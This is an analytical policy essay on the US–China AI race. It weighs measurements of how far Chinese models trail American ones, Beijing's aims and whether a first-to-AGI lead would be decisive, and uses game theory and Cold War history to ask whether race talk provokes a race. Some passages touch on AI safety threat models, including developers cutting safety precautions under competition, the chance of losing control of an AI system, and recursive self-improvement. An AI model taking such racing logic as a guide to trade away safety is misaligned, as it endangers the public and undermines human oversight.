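Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China about AI, goes much further. In April 2026 he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

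Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the most detailed argument, though the company has a commercial interest in the chip controls it recommends. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI. The United States and its allies make nearly all the best chips. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories stay close because they have talented researchers, evade the chip controls and use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If Washington stopped the evasion and the distillation, the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. As AI does more of the research, an advantage in chips would produce better methods and then a lasting lead.

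Anthropic fears what the Chinese government would do if China led in AI. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do much of that work. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles, and Anthropic thinks the military could field a new capability within weeks. The worry about repression is the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone building AGI or on the race having a single winner.

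In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants AI companies to slow down, but he agrees with Bessent about China. In a passage that Bauschard quotes in *The Race to What?* (2026), he warns that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

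Few critics deny that Chinese models are good. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is running the race that Americans describe. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can win it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questions both China's supposed aim and the supposed prize.

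### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that set a record score was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Most measurements from 2026 put leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models. In April the American government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can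 download and run, had trailed closed ones by about four months since January. Many of those open-weight models are Chinese, but not all.

Percentages make the gap sound smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. A South Korean newspaper report, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), says that later that month Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, came fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model.

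A three-point gap could mean a lag of weeks or months, depending on how fast scores on the index are rising. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, a gap of eight points corresponded to four months, or about two points a month. At that pace, a model three points behind is about six weeks behind. On an index where the best models gain only half a point a month, it would be six months behind. Neither figure applies directly to Kimi, because Artificial Analysis uses its own scale, but they show why "3 percent behind" doesn't necessarily mean "nearly level".

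The gap also depends on when it is measured. It looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one, so an average over a year or more is a better guide than any headline figure. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch's index from 169 to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At two points a month, that is two and a half months of progress in a day. Later in November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightened its controls and American companies cracked down on distillation.

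China is also much further behind in some skills than in others. In July the American and British governments tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on hacking tasks and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2 percent, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But in the same week the South Korean article reported that a DeepSeek model was second on a different cybersecurity ranking. A government worried about cyberattacks would need to know which of those two tests better resembles a real attack.

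All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can use, but both countries also have models that are not public. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Anthropic also reports that Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best models. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between public models.

The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At least for chips, this seems inconsistent with Alexandr Wang's claim to Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, is projected to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an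 analysis cited by Anthropic. Some of China's supply is hidden. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, but smuggling on that scale wouldn't close a sevenfold gap.

A shortage of chips has not yet kept Chinese models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used nearly 90 times as much computation to train Grok 3 in early 2025 as DeepSeek used for its R1 model, yet the two scored about the same. Anthropic would reply that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, and that DeepSeek benefited from other people's discoveries. Both points are reasonable, but in making them Anthropic would be conceding that a follower can get quite close with a fraction of the computation.

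The claim that China is close is mostly true if "close" means four to eight months behind the United States on general tests, but false if it means level.

### Past claims, too high and too low

Predictions about Chinese AI have a short history, but some of them can already be checked.

| Date | Claim | What happened | How it rated China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman: China has begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No public evidence of one, and American models set every record from 2023 to 2025 | Apparently too high |
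| 2021 | National commission: China could take the lead in AI within a decade | The United States still leads | Open until 2031 |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt: the United States is probably two or three years ahead | DeepSeek matched OpenAI's new kind of model in four months | Too low |
| Before 2026 | Several experts: China is not serious about AGI | DeepSeek and Moonshot say that AGI is their goal | Too low for the companies, open for the government |
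| July 2026 | Axios: China "just erased" the American lead | Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the best American models at hacking | Too high |
| July 2026 | Analysts: Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within weeks | Its successor came within three points in October, then the American record rose again | Partly right |

The biggest surprise came in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed other companies that the approach worked. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's small o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, scored 141. Schmidt's estimate of two or three years is particularly striking because he had led the commission that warned about China in 2021, and it shows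 that someone who overrates a rival's prospects can still underrate its present skill.

After R1, some people made the opposite mistake. The four-month lag was the smallest that Epoch AI recorded in three years, and it didn't last. DeepSeek's December 2025 model scored about the same as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Eighteen months after R1, Kimi K3 caused alarm again. Axios had some basis for its headline, since Kimi had beaten a recent Anthropic flagship in a ranking based on text tasks and cost 40 percent less. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected the gap to narrow within weeks. The hacking test came out six days after the Axios article.

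Six claims are far too few to establish a general bias, but they don't look like the American forecasts of Soviet weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, which were nearly all too high. Informed Americans have overrated and underrated Chinese AI within months of each other, mostly by treating the latest release as the trend.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Thompson interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) because people in the AI industry kept admitting that they knew little about China and then justifying American strategy by what China would do. One of the experts, Sheehan, said that Xi Jinping thinks AI will help a huge number of industries. China's biggest recent policy, AI+, aims to put AI into manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan also call for this. Sheehan contrasted China's approach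 with that of the United States, where people judge each new result by whether it brings AGI nearer.

Others who study China have reached similar conclusions. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argued that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever they cost, while China is trying to get its models used as widely as possible. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to Beijing's policies and partly to limits on what Chinese companies can build.

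Sheehan says that Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than about any other technology, and according to Anthropic, they have put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But a government can spend heavily on AI for factories and hospitals without trying to build a machine that outthinks people at everything.

Recent evidence shows that the experts who said China had no interest in AGI were wrong about at least some of its best laboratories. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's purpose was to build AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that other Chinese companies had talked on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. Chinese researchers are also publishing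 more papers on "L5" systems that could manage their own improvement without people.

Liang's remarks deserve the same caution as Altman's in 2017, because both men were talking to people with money, and grand ambitions help to raise it. Liang's remarks were leaked, which makes them somewhat better evidence than a press release, but they don't show what Xi thinks.

Chinese researchers may also mean something different by "AGI" than Americans do. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that they tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software improving itself very quickly. Each view suits the country's strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but a weaker robotics industry. Assuming that the two countries share one view of AGI would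 be similar to the mistake RAND's analysts made about Soviet bomber bases.

Beijing's willingness to let companies release their AI models is a rough test of its aims. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world should be reluctant to let its best laboratories give their models away. Suppose such a government would allow it 20 percent of the time, and a government that mainly wanted AI widely used would allow it 80 percent of the time. Since Beijing has allowed it, someone who began at even odds should now put only a 20 percent chance on Beijing seeking a decisive lead.

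The figure of 20 percent may be too low. A country that is behind loses little by publishing models its rival has already surpassed, and free models take customers from American companies, which Lohn thinks is part of the purpose. If there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese government seeking a decisive lead would allow publication, the chance that it seeks one falls only to 38 percent. It would be much stronger evidence of a race if Chinese officials stopped their companies from publishing models and research, or gave most of the country's chips to one secret project. Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States had a bomb project from a similar halt in publication.

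The Chinese government might also gain from AGI without having sought it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had it first. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, grants that Chinese law on software flaws might require something like this, though it is unclear who the law covers. An American official can reasonably worry about what DeepSeek will build even if Xi cares mainly about factories, but shouldn't describe DeepSeek's ambition as a decision of the Chinese state.

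### Would the first to AGI dominate?

The argument for a decisive advantage depends on AI speeding up its own improvement. Suppose that the amount of research a country's AI can do doubles every D months, and that one country is L months ahead of another on the same path. The leader can do this many times as much research as the follower:

ratio = 2^(L / D)

If the amount of research doubles every year, a six-month lead means 1.4 times as much research. If AI self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead means 64 times as much. This is why people who expect fast self-improvement care so much about a lead of a few months.

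Arbel and Tokson think the growth would slow because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI would run short of chips, factories and electricity. Ding argues that even a great invention takes a long time to change a country's power. Armies took decades to absorb electricity, and they gained more from better communications and logistics than from dramatic new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

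Both articles came out in May 2026, and the case for fast self-improvement has since grown stronger. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored above the recent trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one result. Ding's earlier joke that AGI is always two years away from being two years away is now less convincing.

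Ding also accuses Anthropic of moving its dates, because Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company's paper is about 2028. This is a little unfair, since in the paper Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which doesn't contradict Amodei's forecast.

Even very fast research would not by itself let one nuclear power dominate another. Bessent fears, in Sheehan's summary, that a China with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience. To do that, China would have to find American missile submarines at sea, among other things. Superintelligence might invent the kind of detector Team B imagined, but China would still have to build, test and deploy it in secret against a country with AI of its own. Sheehan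 reports that specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so an American superintelligence would have trouble disarming China too.

Ideas about AI also spread quickly. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Some technologies stay in one place for decades, such as Arbel and Tokson's examples of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. If self-improving AI came to depend mostly on huge numbers of chips, it would become more like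 them, which would help the country with 72 percent of the capacity.

Amodei's example of drones is more plausible than Bessent's scenario of permanent subservience because it doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Better software could make drones more dangerous, and China can build a great many of them. But Bauschard points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, none of which a higher test score provides. This argument implies that American officials should worry about Chinese manufacturing at least as much as about whether a Chinese model leads a ranking.

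A decisive advantage is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely, and advocates of the idea rarely give a probability. They also don't usually say how long a lead would have to be or what its holder could then do. Bauschard asks these questions, and also asks whether the advantage would survive the next model release. Until somebody answers them, no measurement of American or Chinese models can count against the claim.

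### Does the United States have to hurry?

Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wants Washington to test whether China would agree to slow down, quotes the remark. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, went further in an order on military AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI do what people intend.

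Hegseth's statement compares two risks without giving a size for either. Suppose hurrying cuts the chance of China reaching AGI first from 30 percent to 20, but raises the chance that people lose control of an AI system from 5 percent to 20. If the two disasters are equally bad and don't overlap, the total risk rises from 35 percent to 40. With some other numbers, hurrying would be right. An official who wants to hurry should at least give his estimates of both risks.

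Fear of China doesn't automatically lead to calls for speed. Amodei shares Bessent's view of a Chinese lead but still wants American companies to slow down, let outside evaluators work inside them and agree on safety standards. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies should slow down by no more than the length of their lead. A lead of seven months would then allow up to seven months of extra safety work, and a lead of a few weeks would allow almost none. Exaggerating how close China is therefore understates the time available for safety work. Someone who puts the lead at two years, as Schmidt did, could make the opposite mistake and slow down too much.

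Hurrying may also add less to the American lead than it seems to. Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security. If a follower copies each advance after about seven months, an American company that reaches AGI a year sooner also gets its rival there a year sooner, and the lead is still seven months. This partly fits the record since 2023, as Chinese models have stayed between four and fourteen months behind although American companies have moved very quickly. But a follower that runs out of chips can't copy everything, and a faster leader would then pull away.

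Chip controls, better security at AI companies and measures against distillation could each lengthen the American lead without companies having to develop models faster and cut the time for safety tests. Anthropic relies mainly on such measures, and warns in its paper that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before taking sensible precautions. Arbel and Tokson prefer to support chip design, data centres and power generation, while keeping the usual practice of weighing a rule's benefits against its costs.

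Not all the critics think that the United States could safely stop. Sheehan accepts that American companies face a prisoner's dilemma with China, in which each side has a reason to press on even though both might be better off slowing down together. This is a sound argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one for removing safety rules, since a country can stay ahead of a rival that is months behind without going as fast as it can.

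### The missile gap, point by point

Critics sometimes call the race with China a new missile gap. The comparison works in some respects.

| | Missile gap, 1957–61 | AI gap, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the alarm | A Soviet missile test and Sputnik | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Who was ahead | The United States | The United States, by some months |
| Counting what the rival has | Impossible until spy satellites flew | Anyone can test a published model |
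| What stayed hidden | Which missiles Soviet leaders would build | Unreleased models and smuggled chips |
| How analysts judged capacity | They extrapolated from American industry | They track chip production and shipments |
| Mirror-imaging | Soviet leaders would build missiles at an American pace | Chinese leaders must want AGI as Silicon Valley does |
| Time to correct the error | About four years | Six days, for Kimi K3's hacking skill |

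In both cases, one impressive achievement convinced Americans that a rival was about to overtake them, and people filled the gaps in their knowledge with American assumptions. The Soviet Union did not want its first ICBM in large numbers, and China may similarly want its good models mainly for purposes other than AGI.

The comparison with Soviet missiles fails when it comes to testing. In 1959 the CIA and Air Force intelligence could argue for months about missiles that neither had seen. When Moonshot publishes a model, a researcher in London or Washington can download it and test it. The missile forecasts were wrong by hundreds of missiles, while serious estimates of the AI gap differ by a few months. Official forecasts also did much to inflate the threat in the 1950s, whereas the American government's AI testing centre has been less alarmed than the newspapers.

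Downloading a model does not reveal why a government allowed its release or what the company plans next. Americans judging China's intentions are in much the same position as the people who argued about Soviet aims in 1976. They have speeches, plans, a leaked transcript and some behaviour that fits more than one explanation. The AI claims are also harder to refute in one way, because Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" lacks the numbers and dates that the missile forecasts had.

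A real change can follow a false alarm, as the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s followed the missile gap. People were right to laugh at Axios in July, but the American lead in AI is not necessarily permanent. China could catch up if it obtained enough chips, or if a new method made chips matter less.

### Which claims look inflated?

The claim that China is close behind the United States in AI shows few signs of threat inflation. Independent organisations measure the gap often, publish their results, and have both overestimated and underestimated it. The exceptions are headlines and speeches that describe a lag of a few months as parity.

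The claim that Beijing wants to reach AGI first shows signs of a double standard. An analyst who treats Liang's remarks as a guide to Chinese policy but dismisses the government's own plans as camouflage will find a race whatever those plans contain. Some critics made the reverse mistake of treating AI+ as proof of what private companies wanted. It is also circular to argue that China must be racing because AGI would be decisive, and that AGI must be decisive because China is racing.

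Bessent's version of the decisive advantage claim looks the most inflated, though he may sincerely believe it. He presents the worst outcome as the expected one, gives no date or threshold, and doesn't explain how a better model would disarm a nuclear power. The AI Action Plan's weaker claim, that the leader would gain broad economic and military benefits, is reasonable and hardly anyone disputes it, but it doesn't make the contest a matter of survival.

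A smaller problem with the case for chip controls is that neither result counts against it. Supporters can say the controls work if Chinese models fall behind, and blame smuggling and distillation if they keep up. Anthropic has at least given a figure that could turn out to be wrong, an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington follows its advice. If Washington does and Chinese models are still only half a year behind, Anthropic will need to revise its account of why they keep up.

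The call to hurry is a policy, so it can't be inflated in quite the same way, but its urgency depends on the claim with the least evidence, that of a decisive advantage. An American official who dropped that claim would still have good reasons to protect chips, test Chinese models and prepare for better drones, but would struggle to explain why there is no time to test American models.

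## Does talk of a race help to cause one?

A claim that countries are in a race can start out false and become true because people act on it. If American officials believe that China is racing to AGI, they may speed up American programmes, and Chinese leaders who notice may start the race the Americans thought they were already in. This criticism is different from a charge of exaggeration, and a critic who makes it has to show that the talk changed what people did in both China and the United States.

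### How a false belief can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined such a prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it true. In one of his examples, a sound bank fails in 1932 because people hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, do not change a comet's orbit. Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each responds to the other's moves, both build up weapons, and the expectation helps to cause the war. The people who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right.

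With AI, the process would begin when American officials came to believe that China was racing. They would speed up American programmes or try to slow Chinese ones, which would alarm Chinese leaders and lead them to speed up their own programme. The Americans would then see China racing, as they had predicted, and speed up again. The process would stop if any step failed, for example because Chinese leaders didn't notice, didn't care or had too few chips to respond.

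The third step can happen even if nobody is hostile. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state often can't make itself safer without making others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast. When Germany began to build a strong fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat. They often overlooked that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies. AI can also serve both defense and attack, since a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

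The danger grows when officials don't realise that they can frighten people. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and added the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be a sign of guilt. But a frightened Soviet government would have objected as well as an aggressive one, so Acheson could infer much less from the objection than he thought.

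Officials can also forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### When restraint invites the rival forward

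Many officials draw the opposite lesson from history. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this "spiral model" with a deterrence model, in which conflicts begin with concessions. A rival that wins a concession concludes that threats work and makes further demands. When the other side then stands firm, the rival may not believe it is serious and may go far enough to start a war.

Jervis, who did much to explain the security dilemma, thought that people could worry about it too much. In the 1930s British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their view of how the First World War had started. They treated an aggressor as if he were merely insecure, and Jervis writes that this policy helped to destroy Europe.

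Scott Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't is a mild version of the deterrence view. Both models predict that a rival will build up, so a build-up alone can't show which is right. They differ on what happens when one side holds back. The Cold War offers a partial test. The United States stopped adding ICBMs while the Soviet Union continued, but it was putting more warheads on its missiles at the time, so Soviet planners had not seen much restraint. The continued Soviet build-up is therefore only weak evidence for the deterrence view.

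### Two games

A simple game shows when beliefs about the rival matter. Each country chooses to race or to hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Jervis calls this kind of game the Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. If the hunters all keep their places, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that another hunter will.

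Let p be the chance that the rival races. The expected results are:

Hold back: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p

Race: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Holding back is better when 4 − 4p is more than 3 − p, that is, when p is below 1/3. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is racing. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. Then an alarming report persuades them that the chance is 40 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although nothing about the rival has changed. If the rival finds out and uses the same arithmetic, it races too. In this game, then, a false report can cause a race that leaves each country with 2 instead of 4.

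Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which exceeds 4 − 4p by 1 + p. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so telling officials the truth about the rival would not change their best choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Matt Sheehan thinks American companies face with China. A second set of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly distinguishes spirals fed by misperception from "tragic" ones that come from real competition for security. Better information could end the first kind, but ending the second requires an agreement that each side can check or some change in what the winner gains.

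People who disagree about whether talk matters may therefore be disagreeing about the prize. A payoff of 5 fits better if the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, though 3 may be closer if its rivals would catch up within months. But officials choose according to the payoffs they believe in, and talk can also change those beliefs. Anyone who persuades them that the winner takes everything has moved them from the first game to the second, even if the real payoff is still 3.

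Talk about how bad it would be to lose has a similar effect. Bessent has said that losing in AI would mean "game over". If officials think that holding back alone would be worth −6 instead of 0, the threshold in the first game drops from 1/3 to 1/9, and a small suspicion that the rival is racing is enough to start a race. A comfortable lead has the opposite effect. If a country that holds back alone would still get 1.5, it can wait until the chance that the rival is racing reaches 2/3.

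Jervis makes this point with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed on the chance that the Soviets were building the bomb and still disagreed about what to do.

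Even in the second game, repetition can give the countries a reason to cooperate. Suppose each country promises to hold back until the other races, and to race from then on. A country that breaks the promise gains 1 in that round, because it gets 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round. Holding back is better if the chance of another round is always above 1/3. Someone who believes that the first AGI settles the contest for good expects no later rounds, so the belief in a decisive advantage also removes this reason to cooperate.

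### How hostility makes a race more dangerous

These games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead asked how much safety competing AI developers would give up to get ahead. They assumed the first advanced AI would be so powerful that finishing first would matter enormously.

In their model, n teams compete. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a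 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so:

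s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n). The table gives results for μ = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and his colleagues derived.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
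| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

These results are useful for comparing races, not for forecasting, because the size of μ is arbitrary and a larger μ would make every race safer. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises it, since a leader who knows a rival is close has good reason to skimp on safety.

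Race talk bears most directly on enmity. A company that thinks a Chinese success would be about as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity close to e = 1, and will accept much more risk than one that would find it merely disappointing. Frequent public rankings of models may also do some harm, although they protect against false alarms about who is ahead.

Jervis's view that inspection would help rivals cooperate is compatible with the finding about information. He meant knowledge of whether the other side is keeping its word, while the finding concerns knowledge of how capable it is. An American laboratory that learns a Chinese model is three points behind may cut its tests short, but it would have less reason to if it could also confirm that the Chinese developers were finishing theirs.

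The model can't show that talk starts a race, because the teams are racing from the outset. It also takes little account of followers. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders and done good business, and if followers can keep doing that well, a laboratory has less to gain by taking risks to come first.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

The best-known race against an imaginary competitor was in the Second World War. Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to pursue an atomic bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would get one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to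 affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The United States went ahead and in 1944 spent 0.4 percent of its economic output on the project.

The fear of a German bomb was false, but it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because Germany never joined the race. The American project was secret, so it gave German leaders little cause for alarm. But it helped start a race with the Soviet Union, which was not its target. Soviet spies stole its secrets, which sped up the Soviet bomb, and the sudden silence of American physicists had already alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov.

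The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nevertheless judges that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, since by the insurance argument even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly justified the effort. The scientists lacked good intelligence on the German programme, which might have let them slow down or stop. Einstein and Szilard later called their part in the project the greatest mistake of their lives.

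### Action and reaction in the Cold War

American intelligence officers almost never asked whether Soviet forces were partly a response to American ones. Garthoff found that, with rare exceptions, the estimates treated Soviet plans as fixed. Yet an estimate could change American policy, which could then change what the Soviet Union built. Garthoff attributes this oversight partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

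The missile gap may be an example of talk of a race helping to cause one. Americans wrongly believed that they were behind, and went on to deploy more than a thousand ICBMs. The Soviet Union then deployed more than a thousand of its own. Former Soviet officials said it did so out of fear of falling behind, but Team B cited the build-up as evidence of what Soviet leaders had wanted all along.

The order of events fits the idea that talk of a race helped to cause one, but two facts weaken it. The United States kept building missiles after satellites had disproved the missile gap by 1961, so something besides the false belief was driving the programme. The Soviet arms industry also delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, so part of the Soviet build-up would probably have happened whatever Americans did or said.

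Andrew Marshall's view of how strongly the Soviets reacted to American actions varied with the subject. His theory of competing bureaucracies implied that American actions had little effect on Soviet programmes, while his office's case for the B-1 bomber assumed a strong Soviet reaction. The two positions are consistent if a bureaucracy reacts strongly to threats in its own field and ignores others, which is plausible for a service whose whole job was to shoot down bombers.

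Another objection comes from Albert Wohlstetter's work. If American forecasts were mostly too low after the missile gap, exaggeration can't explain much of what the United States built in those years. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the whole arms race on inflated threats, but it doesn't show that the two countries ignored each other, because a country can react to weapons that exist.

Statistics are of limited help in showing whether one country's build-up caused another's. The Soviet build-up after 1968 was almost the same size as the American one just before it. This may have been a delayed reaction, but it could also be that both countries were adopting the same technology and the Soviet Union was slower. Weapons also take years to plan, so a country may start reacting to a rival's announcement before the rival has deployed any missiles. A better test would be to find changes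 in one country's programme that had nothing to do with the rival, such as a cut after a change of government, and check whether the rival's plans changed afterwards.

Believing in a coming war is evidently not enough to cause one, since the war predicted early in the Cold War never came. In November 1950 the agencies warned of a "grave danger of war" and expected relative Soviet strength to peak in about 1952. Garthoff notes that worst-case estimates usually placed a Soviet attack eighteen months to two years away, and that this date kept moving later.

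### How officials describe the AI race

For AI, there is good evidence of the first step, the belief that China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's announcement in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The belief crosses party lines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes an account by people who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials. They reported that every conversation came back to China, and that the officials judged each move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead.

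The second step, from belief to policy, is harder to establish. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which at least shows that people have used the race to justify a very large programme.

Politicians also use talk of a race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." The paper describes a bargain in which governments give up safety rules at home in the hope of staying ahead, and weaken international agreements to vague statements of principle. The quotation shows how Cruz argued, but he might have opposed the rules anyway for other reasons.

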